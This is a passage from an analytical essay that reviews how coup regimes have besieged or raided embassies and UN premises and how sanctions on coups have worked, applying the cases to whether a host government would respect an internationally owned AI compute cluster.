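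Brazil's foreign minister, Celso Amorim, described the siege four days later at the UN Security Council's *6192nd meeting* (2009). He said the regime had cut off electricity, water and telephones, jammed mobile phones, restricted food and set up loudspeakers outside. Police would not let anyone who left return, he said, and had already kept out the wife of the chargé d'affaires. Amorim was arguing Brazil's case, but reporters at the scene confirmed the cuts to electricity, water and telephones.

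He worried more about two other moves, which he took as preparation for a raid. A bailiff had come with a search warrant, and embassy staff turned him away. The regime had also written to Brazil's foreign ministry about "one of the facilities that the Brazilian Government still maintains in Tegucigalpa", as if the building were no longer an embassy.

Amorim asked the Council for a clear statement, which he said would deter the regime from going further. He got one the same day. According to UN News' *Security of Brazilian Embassy in Honduras must be ensured* (2009), the Council's members condemned the intimidation and told the regime to stop harassing the embassy and to restore its utilities and food. All fifteen members have to agree to such a press statement, so no member blocked it to protect Micheletti. But a press statement is not legally binding and carries no penalty. The Rio Group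 (2009), a forum of Latin American and Caribbean states, had demanded respect for the embassy's inviolability three days before the Council's statement.

The regime responded that weekend by giving Brazil ten days to hand Zelaya over or make some other arrangement for him, such as asylum in Brazil. Otherwise, foreign minister Carlos López said, Brazil would lose its right to an embassy. Because Brazil had broken off relations, it would also have to take down its flag and shield, and the building would become "a private office", according to NWA Online's *Honduras suspends rights, warns Brazil* (2009). López was wrong in law, because inviolability outlasts a break in relations. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, rejected the deadline and demanded an apology, according to MercoPress' *Brazil rejects “ultimatum” from Honduras de facto government* (2009).

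López told reporters that the government had no plans to storm the compound, according to Trend. But he also said the army had stayed outside "out of courtesy", which Brookings' *State of siege in Honduras* took as a hint that the army would enter within days.

When the deadline passed in early October, the soldiers stayed outside and continued the siege. CEPR reported that Brazil's ambassador to the Organization of American States (OAS) described glaring lights and loud noise that kept the occupants awake. On 21 October, the OAS permanent council's *Condemnation of the Acts of Intimidation against the Embassy of Brazil* (2009) demanded that the forces around the building withdraw. The harassment had not ended almost four weeks after the Security Council's statement.

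A week later the regime, which hardly anyone recognised, sued Brazil at the International Court of Justice. In its application, filed as the Republic of Honduras, it complained that Zelaya was using the embassy as a platform for propaganda while the country prepared for an election on 29 November. It asked the court to declare that Brazil had no right to allow this. Its soldiers were around the building, but the regime did not ask for permission to enter. It accepted the rule that kept them out, conceding that Brazil "rightly demands" the security and inviolability of the premises.

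Brazil replied at once that Micheletti's government had no standing to bring the case, according to Gray-Block's *Honduras takes dispute with Brazil to U.N. court*. Zelaya's foreign minister, Patricia Rodas, also wrote to the court to say that the ambassador who had signed the application no longer represented Honduras, and named a replacement. The International Court of Justice's *Certain Questions concerning Diplomatic Relations (Honduras v. Brazil)* (2010) records that the judges decided to take no further action for the time being. A later Honduran government withdrew the case in 2010, so they never had to choose between the two foreign ministers. The owners of a cluster could face the same problem immediately after a coup if two people both claimed to speak for the host.

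The election went ahead, and Porfirio Lobo, an opposition candidate, won. The Los Angeles Times' *Zelaya goes into exile in Dominican Republic* reported that Zelaya left the embassy on 27 January 2010, the day Lobo took office, and went to the Dominican Republic under a deal that its president had brokered. Zelaya had been inside the embassy for 128 days, and nobody had entered to seize him.

### Why nobody raided the embassy

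The regime's court papers suggest that it accepted the law, or at least wanted foreign governments to think so. Its behaviour elsewhere shows that the embassy's status made some difference. In the week after the ultimatum, soldiers raided and closed Radio Globo and the television station Channel 36, which supported Zelaya and had no diplomatic protection. The regime had a similar reason to silence Zelaya, who was calling for protests from inside the embassy, but it besieged the embassy instead of raiding it.

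But the embassy, unlike Radio Globo, had a foreign government behind it, so the comparison can't separate respect for the rule from fear of what Brazil and its friends would do. The United States had already responded to the coup by revoking officials' visas and withholding millions of dollars in aid, as The Washington Times (2009) reported, while the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank had suspended lending. Micheletti said his government would not give in, but he still had something to lose, because the regime's way out was an election that other countries might accept. The Brookings essay, written during the ultimatum, argued that the authorities had to leave the embassy alone to keep even a dim hope of such acceptance. By May 2010 the United States, the European Union and most of Central America had recognised Lobo, according to Stabroek News' *Honduras drops World Court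 case against Brazil* (2010), although Brazil and other South American governments still shunned him.

The regime also had little to gain from a raid. Zelaya had no soldiers and could not leave the building without risking arrest, and the regime only needed to keep him there until the vote, about two months later. In the model of the faction's decision, Δp was small, so even a modest expected penalty could have deterred a raid. Honduras is therefore good evidence that a regime will leave a protected building alone when it can get most of what it wants from outside, but weak evidence that the same regime would have left a useful machine alone.

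### Chile after 1973

After a junta overthrew Chile's President Salvador Allende on 11 September 1973, thousands of Chileans and foreigners climbed walls or talked their way into dozens of embassy buildings in Santiago. Police and soldiers guarded the streets to keep more people from getting in, and sometimes shot at those who tried. On the first night, troops exchanged fire with people inside the Cuban embassy. But the junta mostly left those who got inside embassies alone, and over the following months it gave thousands of them safe passage out of the country.

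The junta also tolerated refuges that had no diplomatic status. Chile had taken in many refugees from dictatorships elsewhere in Latin America, and the junta regarded them as subversives. The UN's refugee agency and a committee of Chilean churches reached an agreement with the junta to shelter them in church buildings and similar places until other countries accepted them. Soldiers mostly respected these refuges too. In this case the junta was keeping a promise it had made itself only weeks earlier, not one it had inherited.

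The junta had selfish reasons for this restraint. It could remove opponents through exile without trying or killing them, and it wanted recognition and loans from some of the governments whose embassies were sheltering them. It also used its legal powers against diplomats. Sweden's ambassador, Harald Edelstam, had taken the Cuban embassy under Swedish protection and helped many people escape arrest. In December 1973 the junta expelled him, as Article 9 of the Vienna Convention allowed.

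The embassies' protection did not extend beyond their walls. DINA, Chile's secret police, tortured the opposition activist Lumi Videla to death and in November 1974 threw her body into the garden of the Italian embassy. Newspapers friendly to the regime then blamed the refugees inside for her murder.

Carmelo Soria's case shows that diplomatic status could offer little protection outside the building. Soria, a Spaniard, edited publications for a UN population centre in Santiago, which made him an international official. According to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, DINA agents kidnapped him as he left work on 14 July 1976 and murdered him. The Independent reported that he had been driving an official car with diplomatic number plates. The agents left his body and the car in a stream.

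Soria's killers did not need to enter a UN building, because they knew that he went home in the evening. Engineers at a cluster also go home, so if a host agreement protects the premises but not the staff who live in the city, a regime could easily target them there without violating the premises.

The courts at first closed the Soria case under the regime's amnesty law. His family argued that the amnesty violated a treaty on crimes against diplomats and international officials, and the Supreme Court agreed in April 1994 to reopen the case, according to Amnesty International (2021). Chile had ratified that treaty in 1977, a year after the murder and under the same dictatorship. The final convictions came only in 2023, 33 years after the regime left power. Those convicted were six former DINA agents and two former army members, according to ECLAC, the UN regional commission to which Soria's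 centre belonged.

### Uruguay and Guatemala

Two other Latin American regimes did enter embassies, and both did so within hours of finding a reason.

In Uruguay, President Juan María Bordaberry closed parliament with the army's help in June 1973. The generals removed him three years later and kept governing. About two weeks later, on 28 June 1976, security agents were holding Elena Quinteros, a teacher and member of a banned left-wing party. She said she would lead them to a contact and took them to a street beside the Venezuelan embassy in Montevideo. She then got over a wall into the embassy's garden, shouting her name and asking for asylum. Her captors followed her in and dragged her to a car while embassy staff tried to hold on to her, and she disappeared.

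The agents probably had no time to consult anybody before they entered, but the regime then had several days to correct the breach. Venezuela demanded that Uruguay return Quinteros. A foreign ministry memorandum from early July set out the advantages and disadvantages of giving her back, including the likely damage to Uruguay's reputation. Returning her also carried a risk, because she could have described her treatment to the world. The regime kept her and denied responsibility. Venezuela suspended diplomatic relations, which resumed only in 1985, after civilians had returned to office. In 2010 a Uruguayan court convicted the former foreign minister, Juan Carlos Blanco, over her death.

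The same regime left the Mexican embassy alone while the Mexican ambassador sheltered several hundred Uruguayans there in 1975 and 1976. The law was the same at both embassies, but Quinteros's case differed because she was already a prisoner and was about to escape, and her pursuers were a few steps behind.

General Romeo Lucas García was Guatemala's president in January 1980. He had not staged a coup, but his opponents called the 1978 election that brought him to office fraudulent. On 31 January, peasants from the province of Quiché, students and other activists occupied the Spanish embassy to draw attention to killings by the army. They held the ambassador, Máximo Cajal, and several visitors, including a former vice-president and a former foreign minister of Guatemala.

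Police surrounded the building. Cajal and the Spanish government asked them to stay out, but they broke in that afternoon. A fire started in the room where the protesters had retreated with their hostages, and 37 people died, by the usual count. The protesters had brought petrol bombs, and people still disagree about how the fire began. Cajal escaped. Gregorio Yujá, a badly burned protester, also survived the fire, but armed men later took him from his hospital bed and killed him.

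Spain broke off relations the next day and restored them in 1984. In 2015 a Guatemalan court convicted a former police commander, Pedro García Arredondo, over the deaths. The raid is better evidence of what happens when a regime can describe entry as a rescue than of whether regimes respect quiet embassies. Soldiers at a cluster might say that they had come to free the staff from saboteurs. Whether they may enter is supposed to depend on the director's consent, but in Guatemala City the police entered even though the ambassador had refused consent aloud.

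### Abidjan and Caracas

President Laurent Gbagbo of Côte d'Ivoire lost the November 2010 election, according to the electoral commission and the UN envoy responsible for certifying the result. The Constitutional Council, led by one of his allies, cancelled votes from the north and declared him the winner. His rival, Alassane Ouattara, set up a government in the Golf Hotel in Abidjan. Several hundred UN peacekeepers guarded the hotel, along with former rebels who supported Ouattara.

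Gbagbo's forces blocked the roads, and the UN flew in food by helicopter. At the end of December, Charles Blé Goudé, Gbagbo's youth minister, urged young people to storm the hotel with their bare hands after New Year. The UN Secretary-General warned that an attack could set off wider violence, and the hotel was not stormed. The people inside held out until April 2011, although Gbagbo's troops fired on the hotel in the final days of the conflict. Ouattara's forces captured Gbagbo that month, after UN and French helicopters attacked his heavy weapons.

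A hotel has no inviolability of its own, and Gbagbo had told the peacekeepers to leave the country, so Ouattara depended on a force that could shoot back. The consultants of 1946, who expected UN guards to be little more than a token, were probably thinking of stronger states. In Abidjan, the guards and the former rebels beside them made an assault risky for a divided army, and attacking the guards would have meant attacking the countries that had sent them.

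In March 2024, six aides of the Venezuelan opposition leader María Corina Machado took refuge in the Argentine ambassador's residence in Caracas to avoid arrest. The siege that followed involved no foreign troops. In July, the electoral authority declared that President Nicolás Maduro had won another term, without publishing detailed results. The opposition published tally sheets from most polling stations showing its candidate, Edmundo González, far ahead, and many governments rejected Maduro's claim.

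Maduro's government expelled Argentina's diplomats, who had joined that rejection, and Brazil took over the care of the building. In September Venezuela announced it was withdrawing consent to Brazil's role, and hooded security agents surrounded the residence. The Vienna Convention lets a departing mission entrust its premises only to a country the host accepts, so Venezuela's argument was better than the Honduran one about a private office. But withdrawing consent still gave the agents no right to enter. Brazil said it would stay until Argentina chose a replacement.

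From late November the occupants had no mains electricity, and they ran short of water. One left in December and died the following February. The remaining five got out in May 2025. The American secretary of state called their departure a rescue, while Venezuela's interior minister said his government had negotiated it. The agents had never entered the premises. As in Tegucigalpa, the regime could wait because its opponents could do little from inside.

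### Yemen

The Houthis, an armed movement from northern Yemen, captured the capital, Sanaa, in September 2014 and forced out the president in early 2015. The UN and nearly every government recognise a rival administration based in Aden. The Houthis have still allowed UN agencies to work in the territory they hold, because most of the country's people live there and many depend on aid.

The Houthis have treated UN premises worse than any of the other regimes have. In June 2024 they arrested UN staff at their homes and offices. In August they took over the UN human rights office in Sanaa, made the staff hand over the keys and removed documents, furniture and vehicles. A year later an Israeli air strike killed the Houthi prime minister and several other ministers. The Houthis suspected that UN employees had helped Israel find the ministers. On 31 August 2025 they raided the offices of the World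 Food Programme and other agencies and detained at least 19 people.

In October the Houthis entered a UN compound in Sanaa, held 20 staff there for several days and took phones, computers and servers. The Houthi foreign ministry said that immunity does not cover spying. The UN denied the accusation, and suspicion of abuse does not give a host the right to enter.

By early 2026, the UN reported that the Houthis were detaining 73 of its employees. At the end of January, its coordinator in Yemen reported that the Houthis had entered at least six empty UN offices in Sanaa and taken most of the telecommunications equipment. The UN had already moved the coordinator's office to Aden, and the World Food Programme was laying off its staff in the north. These measures mainly hurt hungry people and don't threaten the Houthis' control of Sanaa.

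The Houthis resemble the pariahs in Guzman's theory of reputation. They were already under UN sanctions, hardly any government recognised them, and they were fighting a war. They also wanted what was in the buildings, including the servers, and could not have got it just by surrounding the compound. They believed the buildings held equipment that could help their enemies and evidence about spies.

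### Siege and entry

| Regime | Premises | What was inside | Entry or siege | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile, military junta, from 1973 | Embassies and UN-backed refuges | Thousands of asylum seekers | Mostly siege | Most went into exile; the junta expelled Sweden's ambassador |
| Chile, same junta, 1976 | None (UN official travelling home) | Not applicable | Kidnapping outside the premises | Final convictions in 2023 |
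| Uruguay, military-backed government, 1976 | Venezuelan embassy | An escaping prisoner | Entry | Venezuela suspended relations until 1985 |
| Guatemala, Lucas García, 1980 | Spanish embassy | Protesters and hostages | Entry | 37 deaths; Spain broke off relations until 1984 |
| Honduras, Micheletti, 2009–10 | Brazilian embassy | The deposed president | Siege | Condemnation; Zelaya left under a deal |
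| Côte d'Ivoire, Gbagbo, 2010–11 | Hotel under UN guard | The recognised president | Siege | The hotel held out until Gbagbo fell |
| Venezuela, Maduro, 2024–25 | Argentine residence in Brazil's care | Six opposition aides | Siege | The last five left in May 2025 |
| Yemen, Houthi authorities, from 2024 | UN offices | Staff, records and equipment | Repeated entry | The UN moved its coordinator and cut its work |

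Four of the seven regimes mainly besieged protected premises, and three entered them. Iran's revolutionaries also entered premises, in Tehran in 1979, and Niger's junta besieged premises in 2023. Including both, sieges outnumber entries by five to four. This balance also depends on counting by regime. If every embassy in Santiago were counted separately, cases of restraint would far outnumber entries, and counting every Houthi raid separately would narrow that gap slightly.

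These seven cases would prove little even if they were a random sample. Three entries in seven cases give a standard 95 per cent confidence interval of about 10 to 82 per cent for the true rate of entry.

What the regimes wanted is more informative than the count. In Santiago, Tegucigalpa, Abidjan and Caracas, the regime's main aim was to stop the people inside from doing anything useful, and a ring of soldiers could mostly achieve that. In Montevideo the agents wanted a person back, and in Sanaa the Houthis wanted records and machines. To get what is inside a building, a regime has to go in or make somebody hand it over.

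A regime could have either kind of interest in a cluster. If it only fears that the other owners will use the machines against it, it can cut the electricity and wait, and the safeguard will still have worked. But a faction that wants to run its own work on the chips is in the Houthis' position, and the four sieges provide little evidence about whether it would stay outside.

How quickly the decision must be made also seems to matter. The entries in Uruguay and Guatemala came on the same day as the incidents that provoked them, when the men at the scene or their immediate superiors had to decide quickly. In Honduras and Venezuela, the regime could wait, so foreign ministries had time to find legal arguments and politicians had time to consider the consequences of a raid. The first night of a coup is probably closer to the Uruguayan case. Yemen is a reason not to rely too heavily on this pattern,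 because the Houthis had held Sanaa for almost ten years before the raids of 2024.

Several of the regimes also argued that the rule didn't apply to the building, instead of rejecting the rule. López called the embassy a private office, Maduro's government withdrew its consent to Brazil's custody, and the Houthis spoke of spies. The owners of a cluster can rule out some of these arguments in advance by stating in their host agreement that the premises stay inviolable whatever happens to diplomatic relations, whoever takes over their care, and whatever the host alleges about the people inside.

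### What a fair count would need

These cases are well known because something dramatic happened in them. Historians rarely write about an embassy that a new junta left alone, and people don't always hear about a director who quietly let the secret police in to avoid trouble.

The bias in the record could make regimes look more willing to break in than they are, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 200 protected buildings held a person or thing that unlawful regimes wanted, and that the regimes entered 14 of them, besieged 36 and left 150 alone. If historians and reporters noticed every entry, half of the sieges and a tenth of the buildings left alone, the record would contain 14 entries, 18 sieges and 15 buildings left alone. Entries would make up about 30 per cent of the recorded cases, although the regimes entered only 7 per cent of the buildings.

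The table is also biased in the other direction when applied to a cluster. Most of the buildings in it held people, many of them already defeated. A low rate of entry into such buildings would not apply to a building whose contents could help the regime win. Both biases could be large, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

A researcher who wanted a fair test would have to start from the seizures of power and not from the famous buildings. Singh's list of coup attempts could supply part of the sample, though it would need coups since 2000, self-coups and presidents who stayed on after losing. For each one, the researcher would list every embassy, UN office and other protected site in the country, including those where nothing happened, and record:

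- what the building held, and whether the regime wanted to contain it, destroy it or use it;
- whether the regime could get the same thing without entering, for example by arresting staff on their way home;
- who guarded the building, and whether they were armed and ready to fight;
- what the regime did, on which day after the seizure, and whether its leaders had ordered it;
- what penalties it was already suffering for the seizure, and what more it had reason to expect for a breach;
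- how it treated similar buildings nearby that had no legal protection.

The last item is most likely to show whether protected status matters at all, as the raids on Radio Globo and Channel 36 did on a small scale. To separate the effect of the law from the power of the state behind it, the researcher would also need buildings with strong foreign backing but no treaty, such as the offices of large foreign companies, and buildings with a treaty but weak backing. The Chilean refuges come close to the second kind, since they had the support of the UN and the churches but not the status of an embassy, and the junta largely respected them. But the junta also wanted the refugees to leave the country, so even there it gave up very little by holding back.

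## Whether breaches and coups have been punished, how hard and how soon

Spain and Venezuela broke off relations with the regimes that raided their embassies, but did little else to punish them. A regime that expects no worse has no strong reason to stay out of an embassy it wants to enter. Iran's rulers faced much harsher punishment over the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran, so their case is a better test of whether harsh punishment restrains a regime.

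### Tehran, 1979

Revolutionaries overthrew the Shah of Iran in February 1979. That month armed militants overran the American embassy, and the new government's deputy prime minister arrived with an armed force and removed the militants within hours. In a second attack on 4 November, several hundred students entered the compound to demand that the United States, which had admitted the Shah for cancer treatment, send him back for trial. They expected to stay for a few days. But Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, the revolution's leader, endorsed the seizure, and the prime minister, Mehdi Bazargan, resigned within two days.

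On 14 November Iran announced that it would withdraw its money from American banks. President Jimmy Carter froze it the same day, though other responses took longer. The freeze eventually covered about $12 billion.

| Day of the crisis | Response |
|---|---|
| 11 | Carter freezes Iran's assets |
| 42 | The International Court of Justice orders Iran to release the hostages while it considers the case |
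| 71 | The Soviet Union vetoes UN sanctions |
| 156 | The United States breaks off relations and bans most exports to Iran |
| 173 | An American rescue attempt fails, and eight servicemen die |
| 197 | The European Community agrees to restrict trade, but exempts contracts older than the seizure |
| 203 | The court gives its final judgment against Iran |
| 444 | Iran releases the last 52 hostages |

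Under the judgment, a host regime that sent "volunteers" into a cluster would be answerable for them. Iran could say that students, not soldiers, had taken the embassy, and the court did not hold the state responsible for the initial attack itself. But it found that, by standing aside, Iran had broken its duty to protect the embassy, and that the students became agents of the state once Khomeini had approved the occupation and decided to prolong it. Iran refused to take part in the case and ignored both rulings.

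Khomeini's faction gained a great deal at home. Bazargan and his moderate ministers had lost office. Four weeks after the seizure, Iranians voted on a constitution that gave supreme authority to a senior cleric, and the official count showed almost unanimous support. Abolhassan Bani-Sadr, who became president in 1980, later recalled Khomeini telling him that the hostages had united the people and silenced opponents of the constitution. The students also published files they had found in the embassy, some pieced together from shredded paper. Khomeini's supporters used the files to accuse moderates of working for the Americans, and a court imprisoned Bazargan's former spokesman.

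In the cost model's terms, the penalty was large and much of it came early, but Khomeini kept the hostages for more than fourteen months after the freeze. One reason is that the state bore the penalty while his faction benefited. The freeze may even have helped him, since it discredited the Iranians who wanted good relations with Washington. Owners who calculate C from a country's losses could therefore overestimate how much it deters the people in charge.

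It is harder to say whether a threat made in advance would have worked. As far as anyone has shown, the students did not consult Khomeini beforehand, so a warning to him could not have stopped them from climbing in. He could have sent them home the next day, as the government had done with the militants in February, and a credible threat of a $12 billion freeze might have influenced that decision. But he could also have sent them home on any day after the actual freeze, and he didn't.

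His position changed later. The Shah died in July 1980, and Iraq invaded in September, when Iran needed money and spare parts for its American aircraft. By then his allies also controlled the new parliament. Under an agreement that Algeria brokered in January 1981, the United States transferred almost $8 billion. Most of it repaid bank loans or went into accounts for settling claims, and Iran received about $2.9 billion directly. The freeze gave Carter something to trade for the hostages, but promising to return the money also reduced the penalty for the original breach. A cluster's owners would have the same difficulty, and if a settlement took 444 days, as it did for the hostages, the struggle for power would be long over.

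Punishing Iran didn't obviously deter other regimes either. Guatemala's police broke into the Spanish embassy less than three months after students entered the American embassy in Tehran, while Carter still had Iran's assets frozen.

### What the studies of coups have measured

Embassy seizures are too rare to study statistically, but political scientists have compiled data on hundreds of coups. Although these data concern the penalty for taking power rather than for seizing an embassy, they can still show whether outsiders punish usurpers and whether the usurpers then change their behavior.

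Democracy clauses come closest to what a cluster's owners would want. These treaty provisions let a regional organisation suspend a member whose elected government falls to a coup. *Regional regimes for the defense of democracy and coups d'etat* (Wobig, 2013) studied the eight organisations that had adopted them. According to its abstract and introduction, which also appear online as *Coup D' tat Prevention* (2017), countries with such clauses had fewer coup attempts between 1991 and 2008, and those attempts succeeded less often. The evidence varied widely between individual cases.

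After every successful coup since 2000 in a country with a clause, the organisation either suspended the country or held back only because the new rulers had promised early elections. So governments do sometimes impose a penalty when a treaty requires it. But suspension does the other members little harm, which may be why they enforced the clauses so consistently. Leaders who fear a coup at home also have a personal interest in punishing one next door. Wobig concludes that if the clauses work only moderately well even though leaders' own jobs are at stake, treaties that matter less to leaders are unlikely to work better. A cluster's owners would have property at stake but not their own jobs.

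The statistics also can't fully separate the effect of a clause from the kind of country that accepts one, since a government that already controls its army may be more willing to sign. In the dissertation's three case studies, Honduras, Mali and Thailand, plotters did consider the clauses, mainly when choosing how to justify the coup and whom to include. In Honduras, for example, the clause influenced Micheletti's insistence that his succession was constitutional, but it did not keep Zelaya in office.

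Shannon, Thyne and colleagues (2015), in *The International Community's Reaction to Coups*, counted the signals that states and international organisations sent to countries after coups from 1950 to 2011. Coups against democracies and in wealthy countries drew more signals. States reacted mainly when a coup threatened a democracy, while organisations reacted mainly to coups in Africa and after the Cold War. To the researchers' surprise, countries with a lot of oil or trade did not consistently get more attention.

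Material interests explained less about foreign reactions than the theory of self-interested states would predict. That is some evidence against the argument that an owner who ignored the coup will act once it loses its share of a cluster. The comparison isn't exact, though, because a signal can be a mere statement, and few of those governments had just lost an expensive asset. The result also suggests that owners would quickly punish a coup in a wealthy democracy even if their cluster were untouched, which would leave them with fewer penalties to threaten when soldiers arrived to take it.

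Domestic and foreign reactions seem to affect how long a coup leader stays in power. In *Even Generals Need Friends*, Thyne, Powell and colleagues (2018) matched records of these reactions with data on coup leaders' time in office. They found that international responses, especially those from strong actors, had what they call a profound influence on tenure. They also found tentative signs that responses from states mattered most during the Cold War and those from international organisations afterwards. But a coup that already looks shaky may draw more hostile reactions, in which case the reactions would predict an early fall without causing it.

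### How much difference aid makes

The most detailed figures are about elections. *Electoral Reversals* (Goemans and Marinov, 2011), a draft of the article published as *Coups and Democracy* (2013), covers 210 periods of rule that began with successful coups in 164 countries. Of the 167 that began between 1960 and 1990, 25 per cent led to a competitive election within five years, compared with 74 per cent of the 43 that began between 1991 and 2004. In both groups, the coup's leader was out of power after about three quarters of these elections.

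They attribute the change to Western donors, who began to insist on elections once they were no longer competing with the Soviet Union for client states. Aid fell by an average of 20 per cent after a coup in the later period but did not fall in the earlier one. In a statistical model of 1991 to 2001, the yearly chance of an election was 12 per cent for a country that depended little on aid and 30 per cent for one that depended heavily on it. Aid made no detectable difference before 1991.

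The contrast between 12 and 30 per cent is extreme, because the model's coefficient implies that the two countries would differ in aid by about 42 per cent of national income, when average aid in the data was 9 per cent. An extra 10 per cent of national income in aid would raise a 12 per cent chance to only about 15 per cent. The estimate is also based on just 46 countries in a single decade, when much else was changing. It suggests that dependence on foreigners makes a regime more likely to do what they want, but not that moderate dependence is enough to make it do so.

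Goemans and Marinov also doubt that outsiders can move fast enough to stop a seizure. In their model, donors influence what the coup leader does afterward. If he tries to keep power, he succeeds with probability β and gets a payoff of 1, or fails and gets nothing. If he holds an election instead, he gets t, the value to him of the policies that the voters choose. He holds the election when t is greater than β, and donors can bring that about by lowering β.

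A captured cluster could raise a leader's chance of holding on without elections after outside pressure has lowered it. Suppose he will do without elections only if that chance is above a threshold, t, of 0.6, and it starts at 80 per cent. Donors threaten to withdraw the money that pays his troops, which lowers his chance to 50 per cent, so he calls an election. If using the cluster to find his opponents added 20 points, his chance would rise to 70 per cent and he would cancel the election. These numbers are invented, but the leaders who gave in to pressure in the 1990s had no such cluster.

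Condemnation might even make a coup leader want the cluster more. Thyne and Hitch, in *Democratic versus Authoritarian Coups*, argue that coup leaders who have the support of foreign democracies have a reason to hold elections, while those whom foreigners condemn tend to become more authoritarian to survive. A junta that has lost its aid, and so has less money to buy loyalty, has more use for a machine that can monitor people.

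### The Sahel after 2020

For a while, the penalties seemed to deter coups in Africa. Powell, Lasley and Schiel (2016), in *Combating Coups D'État In Africa, 1950–2014*, found a decline in coups even more pronounced than the one at the end of the Cold War. They credited the African Union with deterring coups even in countries where it seemed to lack leverage. According to ACCORD, by September 2017 Africa had gone two years without a coup attempt, its longest stretch since decolonisation.

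Soldiers took power in Mali in 2020 and again in 2021, in Guinea in 2021, twice in Burkina Faso in 2022, and in Niger and Gabon in 2023. In Chad, a military council installed the dead president's son in 2021. Chad, Gabon and Guinea later held presidential elections, and the men who had taken power won them. In the earlier data, by contrast, most coup leaders were out of power after the vote.

Mali shows that a regime can get severe sanctions lifted by promising to give up power, and then stay in office. In January 2022 its junta proposed to stay in office for several more years. ECOWAS, the organisation of West African states, closed members' borders with Mali, stopped most trade and froze the country's money at the regional central bank. It lifted these measures in July, after the junta promised a two-year transition. The junta then postponed the election, and in July 2025 a new law gave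 its leader, Assimi Goïta, a renewable five-year term.

### Niger, 2023

On 26 July 2023 Niger's presidential guard detained the elected president, Mohamed Bazoum. Army commanders sided with the guard the next day, saying they wanted to avoid bloodshed, and on 28 July General Abdourahamane Tiani declared himself head of state.

ECOWAS responded on 30 July, faster and harder than it had in Mali. It closed the borders, halted trade and financial transactions, froze Niger's assets and gave the junta a week to restore Bazoum or face possible military action. Nigeria cut off the electricity that supplied most of Niger's needs. Western governments suspended aid. But the juntas in Mali and Burkina Faso said they would treat an attack on Niger as an attack on themselves, and the deadline passed without an invasion.

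The penalties left Niger short of medicines and food. They also led the junta to cut the year's planned spending by about 40 per cent, and Niger missed more than $500 million in debt payments, but Bazoum remained a prisoner.

Meanwhile the junta was pressing France, which had soldiers in the country and refused to recognise the new rulers. On 30 July a crowd attacked the French embassy in Niamey and set fire to a door before security forces drove it back. In late August the junta gave the ambassador, Sylvain Itte, 48 hours to leave. He stayed, because France considered Bazoum the only person who could order him out. Mawad and Liakos reported in *French ambassador is being ‘held hostage at the French embassy’ in Niger* that the junta then revoked his visa and told the police to expel him.

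The police surrounded the embassy but did not enter to remove Itte, the French ambassador. According to President Emmanuel Macron, they also stopped food deliveries, leaving Itte to live on military rations. Africanews' *Macron accuses ruling military in Niger of holding ambassador hostage* (2023) quoted Macron as saying that the junta was "literally" holding the diplomats hostage. France had about 1,500 troops in Niger but did not use them to break the siege. On 24 September Macron announced that the ambassador and the troops would leave. Itte left within days, and the last soldiers left by the end of December.

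France closed its embassy in Niger on 2 January 2024. The French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs said in *Statements made by the Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs Spokesperson* (2024) that for five months the junta had blockaded the building, restricted its staff's movements and turned away new diplomats, "in clear violation of the Vienna Convention". News24's *France shuts embassy in Niger but says it will keep sending money* (2024) reported that France also promised to keep funding organisations that worked in Niger, which was humane and kept the penalty small.

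On 24 February 2024 ECOWAS lifted the border closures, the trade ban and the asset freeze, citing the hardship they caused. Bazoum was still in detention. Niger, Mali and Burkina Faso had announced a month earlier that they would leave ECOWAS, and they left in January 2025. Tiani took the oath as president for a five-year term that March.

When Niger's junta besieged the French embassy, it already faced nearly every economic penalty that its neighbours were willing to impose. Nobody added a comparable one for the siege, so the junta suffered almost no further harm from it. The siege also achieved its purpose, since the ambassador and the French troops left without police entering the compound. Niger is the clearest case of a coup being punished so fully that no further penalties were left to protect an embassy. ECOWAS could hardly have held back sanctions for that purpose, though, because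 it was trying to free an elected president.

The pressure failed this time because Niger's junta had sources of support that earlier coup leaders lacked. After a coup in 1999, the new ruler promised the European Union early elections and asked for aid, which then paid for about 80 per cent of the government's operating budget. *A coup for democracy?* (Goemans 2014) recounts that General Salou Djibo seized power in 2010, secured immunity for himself and his fellow plotters, and then held elections. It argues that coup leaders behaved this way because the loss of Soviet money had left poor countries with no other source of aid. By 2023 there were other sources again. Russia offered the junta military support, and in April 2024 China's state oil company advanced it about $400 million against future oil deliveries.

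Regional organisations may still be the best available enforcers. *Regions and the Defense of Democracy* (2021) finds that global efforts to protect democracies have had little success and gives theoretical reasons to expect regional efforts to do better. Neighbours can close a border or cut a power line, as Nigeria did. The nine founders that Forethought wants for its AI project are spread over four continents, so they would have to rely more on financial and trade restrictions.

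### Days against months

| Case | Main economic penalty | What the regime had already secured | What ended the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, 1979 | Asset freeze on day 11 | The hostages and the prime minister's resignation | A deal to release the hostages in 1981 |
| Mali, second coup, 2021 | Regional embargo after 33 weeks | Control of the government | A promise of elections, later broken |
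| Niger, 2023 | Regional embargo and asset freeze on day 5 | The army's support | Concern about hardship, with the junta still in office |

In each of these cases, the regime had gained what mattered most to it before the penalty came. ECOWAS penalized the regime in Niger after only four days, but the army had backed the coup on the second day.

Delay can make a threat much weaker. Suppose a new ruler thinks he has a 10 per cent chance of losing power in any given week. He would then expect only about a 4 per cent chance of still being in office after 30 weeks. If he cares about sanctions only while he rules, a penalty of 100 that starts to hurt after 30 weeks counts as about 4 when he decides whether to enter the cluster.

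For a ruler whose weekly risk is only half a per cent, the same delayed penalty counts as 86. *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival*, a self-published study, finds that leaders who carry out a self-coup generally last longer than those who first enter office by a coup. Slow sanctions should therefore deter a president extending his own rule more than an officer planning a coup, if foreign governments are willing to impose them on a president they already know.

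Advanced AI could make the delay matter more. Suppose the outcome of a coup normally remains uncertain for two weeks. A freeze on day 5 or day 11 could still persuade a wavering general that the plotters will run out of money. If the cluster helps the plotters find loyal officers, disrupt their communications and finish the coup by day 4, both freezes come too late to influence him and can only make the regime poorer. Nobody has carried out a coup this way, so four days is a guess, but the fastest response in the table came on day 5, so even a modest gain in speed would matter.

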